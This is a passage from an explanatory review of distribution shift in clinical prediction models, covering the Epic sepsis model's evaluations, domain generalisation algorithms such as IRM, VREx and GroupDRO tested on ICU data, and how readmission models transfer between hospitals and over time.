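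Including scores from after the onset of sepsis could account for the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. In the third row, doing so raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.87, above the top of Epic's range. This does not prove that Epic's test included such scores. To find out, someone would have to run version 1 on the three original health systems' records with Michigan's definition and cut-off time. If the AUROC there were also about 0.63, the model would never have been as good as the fact sheet suggested, and moving it to a new hospital would not have made it perform worse.

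For the same reason, version 1 is a weak example of change over time. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents it as one, because Epic used data from 2013 to 2015 and the Michigan data came from 2018 and 2019. But the hospital, the definition and the method of testing also changed, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

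### From a wrong score to a harmed patient

A missed case harms a patient only if staff would have acted on an alert, or if the lack of one reassures them. Kamran and colleagues infer that if clinicians relied on version 1, the 80% of septic patients it did not flag before treatment might receive care too late. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But most patients in Michigan's records had tests or treatment ordered before they met the criteria, with or without an alert. Neither team measured how often a low score led someone to wait.

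*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of staff who receive many false alerts to stop responding to the true ones. Researchers have counted the Epic alerts, and Michigan switched its own off because nurses complained. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% of alerts should be correct for a workable balance, but in Dutta and colleagues' study, version 2 never exceeded 50% at any threshold. Researchers have inferred, but not measured, that nurses come to dismiss alerts for patients who do have sepsis.

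Many hospitals try to limit alert fatigue by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alerts that would have come closer to its onset. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that muting also does not change the accuracy of each remaining alert.

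False alarms can also lead to treatment that patients do not need. Antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, and during the pandemic the alert could trigger a bacterial sepsis protocol for a patient with a virus. Such harm is difficult to detect in the usual data because Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection by an order for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the record meets the definition of sepsis and the false alarm counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis was no more common after version 2 arrived than before. That makes a large effect unlikely, although version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

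Few studies have measured what happens to patients. Kamran and colleagues cite one in which version 1 did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues describe another, by Cull and colleagues (2023), in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. That study identified septic patients from billing codes, and an alert can lead staff to record milder cases. If 15 of 100 septic patients die, and staff then also record 50 milder cases, of whom two die, the odds of death fall by 28% even though no patient benefits.

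Sepsis alerts in general look more promising. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used an alert. However, the systems varied widely, and any before-and-after comparisons among the studies could have the same problem with milder cases. Random assignment avoids that problem. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 septic patients in one emergency department. In the intervention group, staff saw a warning flag in the record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. Since the flag and the message were introduced together,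 the pharmacist may have contributed as much to the gain as the score did.

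## Algorithms that look for stable patterns, tested across regions and years

Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model handles differences between hospitals by learning from each hospital's own records. Domain generalisation is for hospitals that have not supplied records. Its algorithms look for patterns that hold in all the training domains. Computer scientists developed most of these algorithms on images. Two later studies tried them on intensive care records, one across regions of the United States and one across years at the Boston hospital. Neither found an algorithm that reliably did better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which trains a model on all the data pooled together.

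### What each algorithm minimises

As before, R(f, d) is the average error of model f on patients from domain d. When the training domains are equally large, ERM minimises the sum of these errors. The other algorithms replace this sum or add a penalty to it. In most of them, the developer sets the penalty's strength, λ, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error in the worst training domain:

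max R(f, d), taken over the training domains

During training, GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever domains currently have the largest errors. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to ordinary training with particular domain weights. It can therefore find a better mixture of the training hospitals, but it offers no protection at a hospital whose data no such mixture matches.

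*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) introduced VREx, which penalises differences between the domains' errors:

Σ R(f, d) + λ · Var(R(f, 1), R(f, 2), …)

*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains how risk extrapolation extends GroupDRO. GroupDRO minimises the worst weighted average of the domains' errors, with no weight below zero. Risk extrapolation allows negative weights. If a model's error is 5% at one hospital and 25% at another, the worst ordinary average is 25%. With weights as low as −1, the worst case is 2 × 25% − 5% = 45%, the extrapolated error at an imagined hospital that differs from the first in the same way as the second, but twice as much. A model can keep that figure low only by having similar errors everywhere, and the variance penalty is a smoother way to encourage this.

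Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the algorithm of Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the model into a representation Φ, which condenses a patient's record into a few internal features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a risk. It minimises the total error under the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier in every training domain. Each condition is a training problem of its own, so the exact version is very hard to solve. The practical version multiplies the model's output, on the log-odds scale, by a number w fixed at 1, and penalises any domain in which a different w would have been better:

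Σ [ R(f, d) + λ · (slope of R(w·f, d) at w = 1)² ]

A slope of zero means that a small change in w would not reduce the error. Here w has the same role as the number b that corrects a calibration slope, with the intercept unchanged. The penalty therefore favours models whose predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate in any training hospital.

Three other algorithms penalise differences between domains in the distribution of the model's internal features, Φ(X). CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the features' means and covariances. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) uses a more general measure of the distance between two distributions. Adversarial training adds a second network that is trained to predict each patient's domain from the internal features, and trains the main network to make those predictions less accurate. None of these penalties requires patients' outcomes, so developers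 can also apply them to unlabelled records from the hospital where the model will be used, which is a form of domain adaptation.

MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) rehearses the transfer. At each training step it sets some of the training domains aside, adjusts a trial copy of the model on the others and measures the copy's error on the domains it set aside. If θ stands for the model's parameters, F for the error on the domains in use and G for the error on those set aside, it minimises

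F(θ) + β · G(θ − α∇F(θ))

where α is the size of the trial adjustment and β is the weight on the rehearsal. A change to the model counts as good only if it also helps in a domain that did not suggest it. (Anchor regression, which Londschien and colleagues applied to intensive care databases, belongs to the same family.)

### An order flag that reverses

Suppose that half the patients at each of three hospitals have the outcome. Each patient's record includes a physiological sign, such as low blood pressure, and a flag showing whether a doctor has ordered a certain test. Hospitals A and B supply the training data. At hospital C, doctors order the test mainly for patients who are nearly ready to go home, so the flag's association with the outcome is the reverse of that at A and B.

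| Share of patients classified correctly | A (training) | B (training) | C (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the flag alone | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| By the sign alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the pooled data from A and B, the flag is right for 85% of patients (odds of 5.7 to 1) and the sign for 75% (3 to 1). If the two are otherwise unrelated, the ERM model multiplies the two odds when they agree and divides them when they disagree. A patient with a flag but no sign has odds of 5.7/3 = 1.9 to 1, a risk of about 65%. The model's prediction therefore always follows the flag, and it is right for 90% of patients at A, 80% at B and 10% at C.

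GroupDRO also relies on the flag, because the flag predicts better than the sign even at hospital B, its worst training hospital. An algorithm that aligns features would not penalise the flag either, because it is on for half the patients at every hospital.

The flag corresponds to a 90% risk at A and an 80% risk at B, so no single classifier that uses it can be best at both. The sign corresponds to a 75% risk at both. An ideal invariant method would therefore drop the flag, rely on the sign, and classify 75% of patients correctly everywhere, including C.

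VREx, which minimises the sum of the errors plus λ times their variance, selects the sign only if λ is large enough. Measured as the share of wrong predictions, the flag's errors are 0.10 and 0.20, with a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. The sign's errors are both 0.25, with a sum of 0.50 and no variance. VREx therefore selects the sign once λ exceeds 0.20/0.0025 = 80, and with λ set to 50 it selects the flag.

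Whether the sign is the better choice depends on how common hospitals like C are. If a proportion q of future hospitals resemble C and the rest resemble the average of A and B, the flag is right on average for 85% − 75% × q of patients, which is below the sign's 75% when q is more than about 13%. Below that proportion, the invariant model does worse on average, though its worst case is far better.

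Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with the same percentages on pictures of handwritten digits, using colour in place of the flag and shape in place of the sign. ERM classified 87% of the training pictures and 17% of the test pictures correctly. IRM classified 71% of the training pictures and 67% of the test pictures correctly, and its test result was close to the 73% that a model reached on test pictures without colour.

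That success depended on how the researchers chose λ and the other settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the experiment, hiding each of the three domains in turn, and averaged the results. When they chose the settings using only data from the training domains, IRM classified 51.8% of pictures correctly and ERM 52.0%. When they used data from the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Across seven sets of images, with settings chosen from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% and eight alternatives averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. They trained 45,900 networks in all, and their ERM baseline did better than the best earlier published results, most of which had used smaller networks and less careful tuning.

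### Predicting deaths in the South from three other regions

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, asked whether domain generalisation algorithms would do better on hospital data. They predicted in-hospital death from hourly data on the first 48 hours for 30,680 eICU patients, 11.5% of whom died. They trained on patients from the Midwest (10,985), the West (4,527) and the Northeast (2,495), and tested on patients from the South (10,827). The remaining 1,846 patients came from hospitals with no recorded region.

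The team compared ERM with GroupDRO, IRM, VREx, CORAL, MLDG, RVP and IGA. RVP penalises the standard deviation of the domains' errors, whereas VREx penalises their variance. IGA looks for internal features that make the outcome unrelated to the domain once those features are known. The team also trained one oracle only on southern patients and another on patients from all the regions.

On the unmodified data, ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for the southern oracle and 0.878 for the merged oracle, so the seven alternatives had no loss to recover. They scored between 0.856 and 0.876, and stronger penalties could lower the AUROC considerably. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not out of distribution, which agrees with the small regional losses that Singh and colleagues found in the same database.

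They then created shifts of four kinds:

- A false flag: a new yes/no feature copies the outcome but is wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, and for 90% in the South.
- A distorted weight: random noise raises the recorded admission weight of patients who die in two of the training regions and lowers it in the South.
- Death tied to sex, with sex hidden: the team removed patients until 80% of men and 5% of women died in the Midwest, for example, against 10% of men and 50% of women in the South. The model does not receive the patient's sex.
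- Death tied to sex, with sex visible: the same data, but the model receives the patient's sex.

Zhang and colleagues chose each model's settings in two ways, using held-out patients from the training regions or patients whose region was unknown. They gave the second group an intermediate shift, so the false flag, for example, was wrong for half of them. The table shows the AUROC in the South for ERM and for whichever of the seven alternatives did best.

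| Data | ERM, settings from training regions | Best alternative | ERM, settings from intermediate domain | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.879 | 0.876 (MLDG) | 0.871 | 0.869 (MLDG) |
| False flag | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| Distorted weight | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) | 0.561 | 0.669 (RVP) |
| Sex hidden | 0.766 | 0.782 (IGA) | 0.778 | 0.787 (RVP) |
| Sex visible | 0.652 | 0.657 (GroupDRO, RVP) | 0.689 | 0.718 (VREx) |

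The gains were largest for the false flag and the distorted weight, where a single artificial feature misleads the model. Even there, the best algorithms scored far below the figure of about 0.87 reached by a model that never received the feature. When the flag was correct only about half the time in the training regions, ERM made little use of it and scored 0.865.

The "best alternative" columns also make the algorithms look better than they are, because nobody could have known in advance which algorithm would do best. The best was IGA in one row and MLDG, IRM, RVP or VREx in others. The standard deviations over five repeats were mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, about as large as many of the gains.

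With the false flag, the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Using the intermediate domain to choose settings raised ERM's AUROC from 0.305 to 0.678, four times the largest gain that any algorithm achieved under the stricter rule. But an intermediate domain of this kind gives advance information about the shift, and a developer without records from the hospital where the model will be used may not have one.

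In the experiments on sex, no algorithm improved on ERM in both overall accuracy and the gap between men and women in the share of deaths correctly predicted. A few narrowed the gap but had a lower AUROC. Giving the model the patient's sex lowered accuracy and widened the gap, because the model then relied directly on sex.

Zhang and colleagues note that a hospital could train a model on its own patients, and that this did better than domain generalisation in almost all their tests. But their local model was trained on thousands of patients from across the whole South. Few hospitals have that many, and on the unmodified data the local model still did worse than ERM. With the false flag added, it reached 0.963, but only because it learned that the flag was reversed in the South, so it would have failed anywhere else.

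A second set of experiments, on chest X-rays, involved a real shift, and none of the algorithms proved dependable. The models were trained on two US collections and tested on one from a hospital outside the US. For detecting pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718 and an oracle 0.841. CORAL closed about a third of the difference, with 0.756, while IGA and MLDG fell to 0.639 and 0.600. For detecting eight conditions at once, CORAL was slightly worse than ERM (0.855 against 0.862).

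### Twelve years of Boston patients

ERM had lost almost no performance across the eICU regions, but performance at the Boston hospital was known to decline over time. Of the four outcomes Guo and colleagues predicted there, sepsis was the worst affected, with AUROC falling by up to 0.090 for a model trained on 2008–2010 data.

One study treated 2008–2010, 2011–2013 and 2014–2016 as three training domains and tested GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL, MMD and adversarial training on 2017–2019. In separate experiments, CORAL, MMD and adversarial training also received unlabelled patient data from 2017–2019. The fair comparison is with ERM trained on the same years, 2008–2016, because some of any improvement over the model trained only on 2008–2010 comes from having more, and newer, data.

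Across the four tasks, ERM trained on 2008–2016 gained up to 0.049 in AUROC over ERM trained on 2008–2010, but was still as much as 0.071 behind an oracle trained on 2017–2019. The algorithms did not close this gap. Some were significantly better than ERM and some significantly worse, always by small amounts, and the number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference. The paper gives the range of AUROC differences as −0.003 to 0.050, which fits its conclusion that no method was more robust only if positive numbers mean a method did worse than ERM.

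Guo and colleagues illustrated the sepsis results with a scenario of 100 consecutive patients admitted to intensive care in 2017–2019. Eleven of them develop sepsis, and staff act on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Tested on | Septic patients missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
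| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabelled new patients, adversarial training | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The first row shows what clinicians would expect from the original test. The second shows what they would get if nobody updated the model, with one more missed case and seven more false alarms. Retraining on all the data up to 2016 results in two fewer missed cases than leaving the model as it was. Adversarial training adds no visible improvement. The third and fourth rows differ by one false alarm only because of rounding, as both models had a specificity of 0.68.

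The oracle in the last row seems to miss more patients than the model from 2008–2016, but it also flags fewer, about 30 of the 100 against 37. Comparing the models at a fixed threshold of 10% is unfair because they strike different balances between missing patients and flagging them. The AUROC is a fair comparison, and the oracle's is higher.

### The same hospital, with billing codes alone

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of shifts over time that includes data from the Boston hospital, alongside yearbook photographs, satellite images, news headlines and scientific papers. The hospital data cover 270,617 admissions from 2008 to 2019. Models use only diagnosis and procedure codes to predict readmission within 15 days and death in hospital. The benchmark trains them on patients from 2008–2013 and tests them on patients from 2014–2019.

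ERM's accuracy for readmission was 73.0% on held-out patients from the training years and 61.3% on later ones. Its AUROC for death fell from 0.909 to 0.729. These losses are much larger than those in Guo and colleagues' study, and the inputs are a likely reason. The test years include the October 2015 change of diagnosis codes, which would most affect a model that uses only codes. Hospitals also usually assign codes after discharge, so clinicians could not use the death model at the bedside. It is useful for comparing algorithms but provides little evidence of how fast a real alarm's performance would decline.

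Yao and colleagues adapted the algorithms to shifts over time by treating overlapping windows of consecutive periods as domains. They also tried methods that train on each period in turn, such as elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. The table gives averages over the later years.

| Method | Accuracy, readmission | AUROC, death |
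|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.3% | 0.729 |
| GroupDRO | 56.1% | 0.769 |
| IRM | 56.5% | 0.762 |
| CORAL | 57.3% | 0.780 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.4% | 0.621 |

The algorithms' ranking for readmission was almost the reverse of their ranking for death, on the same patients and inputs, so a developer who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL were four to five points worse than ERM for readmission and three to five points better for death. The gain for death may be chance, because ERM's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three training runs. Learning period by period favours recent patients, which seems to have helped with readmission and hurt with death.

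IRM did better in a later comparison on eICU. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) predicted readmission across institutions and reported an AUROC of 0.513 for ordinary training (ERM), 0.543 for both adversarial training and MLDG, 0.583 for IRM, 0.621 for the paper's own method, which discovers its own groups of patients, and 0.693 for an oracle. The baseline may have been weak, though, because 0.513 is barely better than guessing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that careful tuning of ERM could erase the lead of many published algorithms.

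Adversarial training has continued to bring little improvement. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) tested adaptation across hospitals in eICU and across years in another set of US records. The simplest adversarial methods barely improved on the unadapted model, even though that model performed far worse than an oracle.

### Giving old patients new weights

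The algorithms discussed so far need no outcomes from the new period, and most need no data from it. In a study of insurance claims, Lee and colleagues assumed that a developer has a small sample from just after a known shift. Their sample came from the last three months of 2015, right after diagnosis codes changed. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, it held 1,706 patients, compared with 26,408 training patients from before the change.

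Their method gives each older patient i a weight wᵢ, chosen so that the weighted old records resemble the new ones. Let d_k be the share of code k among all recorded codes, after weighting in the old data and as it stands in the new. The main term to minimise is the average squared difference

1/(C − 1) · Σ (d_k,new − d_k,old)²

where C is the number of codes. If a code makes up 10% of the old records and 20% of the new, patients with that code need a weight of about 2 and everybody else about 0.89, supposing each patient has one code. Matching single codes ignores the order in which they appear in a patient's history. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second term, which compares the two groups after a neural network has compressed each history into a short summary. A third term keeps the weights' total equal to the number of patients. The prediction model then minimises Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),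 the ordinary training error with each patient counted wᵢ times.

The table compares this with two adversarial methods that used the same small sample. The figures are AUPRC for predictions a year ahead, on patients from 2016 onwards. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Heart failure | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on older patients | 0.591 | 0.570 |
| Adversarial training, each year a domain | 0.591 | 0.573 |
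| Adversarial adaptation from old to new patients | 0.590 | 0.570 |
| Reweighting | 0.597 | 0.590 |

Reweighting consistently performs better, but by a margin too small to change much at a clinic. The larger claim for it rests on a different comparison, in which a network trained only on the small new sample had an AUROC of 0.582 for heart failure and one trained on the reweighted historical records had 0.660. This shows that historical records are still worth using after a change of codes, but not that the weights made the difference, because the comparison leaves out a network trained on the unweighted records.

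Reweighting is a remedy for covariate shift, but a change in coding can also change the risk that goes with a code. The recorded share of chronic ischaemic heart disease roughly doubled, so the method gives patients from the earlier period with that code about twice the weight. Those patients received the code under the old recording habits and may have been sicker than the many who received it under the new ones, so the reweighted data could match the new share of codes but not the new patients' risk.

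### Why stable patterns are hard to find

**Outcome rates differ between domains.** In the flag example, half the patients had the outcome at every hospital. Real hospitals have different rates, and that alone can make the algorithms fail. Suppose 10% of patients have sepsis at one hospital and 2% at another. If an algorithm aligns the model's internal features so that they look the same at both, the model will flag the same share of patients at both. If that share is 10%, at least eight of every ten alarms at the second hospital are false. If it is 2%, the model misses at least eight of every ten cases at the first. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which feature alignment failed under this kind of shift, and also when the link between features and outcome changed.

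IRM has a related difficulty. Suppose a physiological sign is present in 75% of patients with sepsis and 25% of those without it, at both hospitals. Among patients with the sign, 25% have sepsis at the first hospital but only about 6% at the second, because sepsis is less common there. The sign is biologically stable, but no single classifier that uses it is best at both hospitals, so IRM may discard it.

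Differences in outcome rates between hospitals affect VREx and GroupDRO because rarer outcomes produce smaller errors. A model that gives every patient the hospital's overall rate as their risk has a log loss of 0.325 at a hospital with a 10% rate and 0.098 at one with a 2% rate. VREx would penalise this difference, and GroupDRO would concentrate on the hospital with the 10% rate, though the model cannot distinguish between patients at either. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a version of worst-case training that subtracts a baseline from each domain's error to allow for this, but someone has to choose the baselines. Outcome rates also vary in real data. Death rates in Zhang and colleagues' training regions ranged from 9.4% to 14.4%, and the share of long stays in Boston rose from 28.4% in 2011–2013 to 35.2% in 2017–2019.

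**There are too few domains.** Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, IRM finds a truly invariant rule given at least about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs, this means 199 domains when r is 1 and 52 when r is 50. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues had three domains each. The theorem's number is sufficient but not always necessary. Two domains were enough in the experiment with coloured digits, where only one misleading feature varied, but the number of misleading features in a hospital record is unknown.

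As Zhang and colleagues report, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route: IRM fails unless the training domains cover the space of possible domains. Regions and three-year periods are unlikely to provide that coverage because each averages over many hospitals or months, which makes them more alike than two individual hospitals would be. Greater variety also helps ordinary training (ERM). When Zhang and colleagues doubled the spread between the training regions in the distorted-weight experiment, ERM's AUROC in the South rose from 0.388 to 0.556.

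**The type of shift is unknown.** Feature alignment works only if the distribution of the internal features stays constant, and IRM works only if the risk associated with those features stays constant. If a new treatment lowers the risk for some patients with a given set of measurements, neither stays constant. If new record software moves heart rate to an empty column, a model can't learn what the new column means from the old records, however many hospitals or years they cover. Guo and colleagues attribute their negative result partly to this problem. Even when the right kind of invariance exists, the practical version of IRM can miss it. Zhang and colleagues cite *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) for artificial cases in which this version provably picks an inferior model.

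**Developers have to choose the settings without data from the new hospital.** In the flag example, a developer who compares models on held-out patients from A and B will find the flag right for 85% and the sign for 75%, and will set λ close to zero. Holding out a whole hospital does not help, because a model trained on the flag at B is right for 90% of patients at A. The developer would need data from a hospital where the flag fails to see that the sign is the better choice. Guo and colleagues had this problem in practice, as their selection procedure, which used patients from 2014–2016, tended to pick penalties so small that they hardly affected training. Larger penalties did not improve the results for 2017–2019 either, so in Boston the choice of settings was not the only problem.

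A developer who has records with outcomes from the hospital where the model will be used can include them in the training data. On the data with the false flag, the best algorithm tuned on the intermediate domain reached an AUROC of 0.733, while ordinary pooled training that included southern patients reached 0.767.

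## Thirty-day readmission models moved between hospitals

The algorithms that look for stable patterns did little to improve predictions of death and sepsis, but some papers report that they raise AUROC for readmission by more than 0.10 over ordinary training. Readmission, a return to hospital soon after discharge (usually within 30 days), is harder to predict than death in intensive care and depends more on where the patient received care.

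### An outcome that depends on beds, insurance and home

Patients return to hospital because of illness, but also because they were discharged early, their insurance does not cover follow-up visits, or they have no one at home to help with medicines. Whether a returning patient is admitted also depends on how many beds are free. Patient records contain detailed information about the illness but little about these other factors. According to *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, between 16% and 27% of patients return within 30 days in most healthcare systems. Readmission is especially difficult to predict on general medical wards, because their patients combine many acute and chronic illnesses with frailty and social problems.

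An unrecorded cause can produce concept shift even if the disease behaves identically everywhere. Let U be such a cause, for example living alone. The risk for a patient with recorded features X is an average over U:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) · P(u|X), summed over the values u of U

Suppose that patients with the same recorded features have a 10% risk of readmission if they live with someone and 30% if they live alone, but the records don't show who lives alone. Their average risk is 15% at a hospital where a quarter of them live alone and 25% at one where three quarters do. The same record then corresponds to a different risk at each hospital, and no algorithm can find the reason in the data.

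Admission policy can have a similar effect. Butler and colleagues describe a specialised hospital with strict admission criteria and a community hospital that admits more freely. Either severe heart failure or asthma can lead to admission, so patients admitted to the specialised hospital without asthma must have had worse heart failure. A standard model trained there learns to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission.

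As a hypothetical example of this error, suppose a fifth of arriving patients have severe heart failure and a fifth have asthma, independently of each other. The strict hospital admits only patients with at least one of these conditions. After discharge, 30% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones return. The risk is therefore 30% for its patients without asthma, who are all severe cases, and 14% for those with asthma, of whom a fifth are severe. At a community hospital that admits everyone, the risk would be 14% in both groups, and the transferred model would predict more than twice the true risk for patients without asthma. Exact records of severity would prevent this, since asthma would then add no information.

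### LACE, HOSPITAL and larger models

Many hospitals use one of two simple scores at discharge. LACE adds points for length of stay, emergency admission, comorbidity and recent emergency visits. HOSPITAL uses haemoglobin, sodium, discharge from a cancer ward, procedures, the type of admission, earlier admissions and length of stay. LACE predicts death or an unplanned readmission within 30 days, whereas HOSPITAL predicts readmissions that better care might have avoided. The choice of outcome matters because a patient who dies at home in the first week cannot be readmitted, so the death counts as a good result if the outcome is readmission alone.

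The LACE and HOSPITAL scores both had an AUROC of about 0.7 in their developers' own tests, and later tests elsewhere have often found lower values. *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission* reports that LACE was developed on only 4,812 Canadian patients and HOSPITAL on 9,212 American ones. The scores also reflect local practice. LACE gives four points for a five-day stay and three for a three-day stay, so if a hospital starts sending the same patients home after three days instead of five, their scores fall, although their risk may rise.

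More data helps somewhat. *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission* used records of 96,550 patients discharged from 205 US hospitals in 2016. Its best model used boosted trees and had an AUROC of 0.753 in cross-validation and 0.742 on validation patients. The paper interprets the small difference as a sign that the model generalises, but it shows generalisation to new hospitals only if the validation patients came from hospitals that supplied no training data.

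*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* moved readmission models between two sites, the Boston hospital and one the paper calls EUH. The best locally trained models scored about 64 out of 100 at each site, lower than the models for death. Moving a model to Boston lowered its score by between 1.2 points (decision tree) and 9.6 points (neural network). Moving one in the other direction lowered it by between 4.3 points (logistic regression) and 9.2 points (boosted trees). These losses were moderate, but if the scores are AUROCs, a model at 64 is only 14 points above guessing.

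### A payment rule that changed the count

The meaning of a recorded readmission in the United States changed when Medicare tied hospital payments to it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return more often than expected after certain conditions, initially heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The expected number comes from a model that adjusts for age, sex and recorded illnesses. A hospital's figures can improve because it prevents readmissions, but also because classification and coding change.

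One such change is the use of *observation stays*. A patient who comes back may spend a night or two in a hospital bed "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care and the program does not count as a readmission. Suppose 200 of 1,000 discharged patients come back and need a bed. If the hospital admits them all, its readmission rate is 20%. If it places 30 of them under observation, the rate is 17%, even though the same number of patients came back. A model trained on records from before the change would then predict too many readmissions.

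Doctors mostly use observation stays for milder problems, such as chest pain that may prove harmless. The recorded risk of readmission therefore falls more for people likely to return with those problems than for others, which changes the ranking of patients. An intercept correction would be enough only if observation stays were spread evenly over all patients.

The other change is in *coded severity*. From 2011, a new electronic claims format let hospitals submit up to 25 diagnoses per stay to Medicare instead of nine. Patients with longer lists look sicker, which raises the expected number of readmissions. If a hospital's actual rate stays at 18% while its expected rate rises from 18% to 20%, its ratio of actual to expected readmissions improves from 1.0 to 0.9.

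Longer lists of recorded conditions also make a prediction model overestimate risk. Suppose a typical heart failure patient used to have three recorded conditions and a 20% risk, while a sicker patient had four and a 25% risk. If staff begin to record four conditions for the typical patient, the old model predicts a 25% risk when the actual risk is still 20%.

Recorded readmissions fell and observation stays rose in the years around the program's start, and researchers still dispute how much of the fall came from better care. Records from before and after the program began are two domains, even at the same hospital.

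### A network for patients with diabetes

*Data-Driven Insights into Diabetes-Related Hospital Readmissions in the United States* gives an average 30-day rate of about 19.5% for diabetes-related readmissions between 2016 and 2019, against 13.9% for all causes. Many hospitals have too little data to build their own model for patients with diabetes. *Domain generalization for enhanced predictions of hospital readmission on unseen domains* (Abdel Hai, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a neural network for such hospitals.

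The network, ERR-DGN, converts the records from each site into one common set of internal features and follows how they develop over time. Its last layers are specific to each domain. In outline, training minimises

prediction error + λ · (distance between the sites' average internal features)

This is the same kind of method as the MMD penalty in the previous section, and it has the same weakness when readmission rates differ between hospitals.

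Abdel Hai and colleagues developed the model on the records of 201,688 patients from urban, suburban, rural and mixed hospital systems. They tested it on 67,066 patients at a rural hospital whose records they had not used to develop it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number, was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the baseline models.

An F1 of 0.79 is surprisingly high for readmission. If 19.5% of patients return, and precision and sensitivity are both 0.79, specificity must be about 95%, far higher than an AUROC of 0.7 allows. The score may instead be the average of the F1 scores for patients who returned and patients who did not, weighted by group size. A model that flagged nobody would then score about 0.72, because it would be right about the 80.5% who stayed at home. If so, the baselines were barely better than flagging nobody, and the gain of 0.06 is more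 impressive than the score. AUROC and calibration at the rural hospital would be more informative for a hospital considering the network.

Abdel Hai and colleagues found that performance peaked with three training sites, and suggest that a few varied sites may be enough. That is encouraging for small collaborations, but the result comes from a single test hospital, and a different fourth site might have helped. They also found that performance stayed fairly stable for three years and declined in the fourth, so they suggest retraining at least every three years.

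Borrowed data does not always help when a hospital has its own. *Domain Adaptation Using Convolutional Autoencoder and Gradient Boosting for Adverse Events Prediction* predicted returns to intensive care at a children's hospital in Atlanta. Simple classifiers applied directly to the hospital's own data did better than models that used domain adaptation.

### Treating each patient as a domain

The diabetes network needs a hospital label for each record. Hospital labels may also be a poor way to define domains, because one hospital can treat very different patients and two hospitals can treat similar ones. Several methods therefore define domains by patient characteristics instead of by hospital.

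*ManyDG* (Yang, Westover and Sun, 2023) went furthest by treating every patient as a separate domain. Its network turns a hospital stay into a list of numbers v, and from v it estimates a second list z that should describe only what is specific to the patient. To train z, the network takes two stays by the same patient and rebuilds the features of one from that stay's outcome and the z of the other. The outcome already supplies everything related to the prediction, so z is useful only for what else the two stays have in common.

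The network then removes from v the part that points in the direction of z:

v⊥ = v − z · ⟨v,z⟩ / ⟨z,z⟩

Here ⟨v,z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of v and z. If v is (3, 4) and z is (1, 0), the part of v along z is (3, 0) and the remainder v⊥ is (0, 4). The model predicts the outcome from v⊥ alone.

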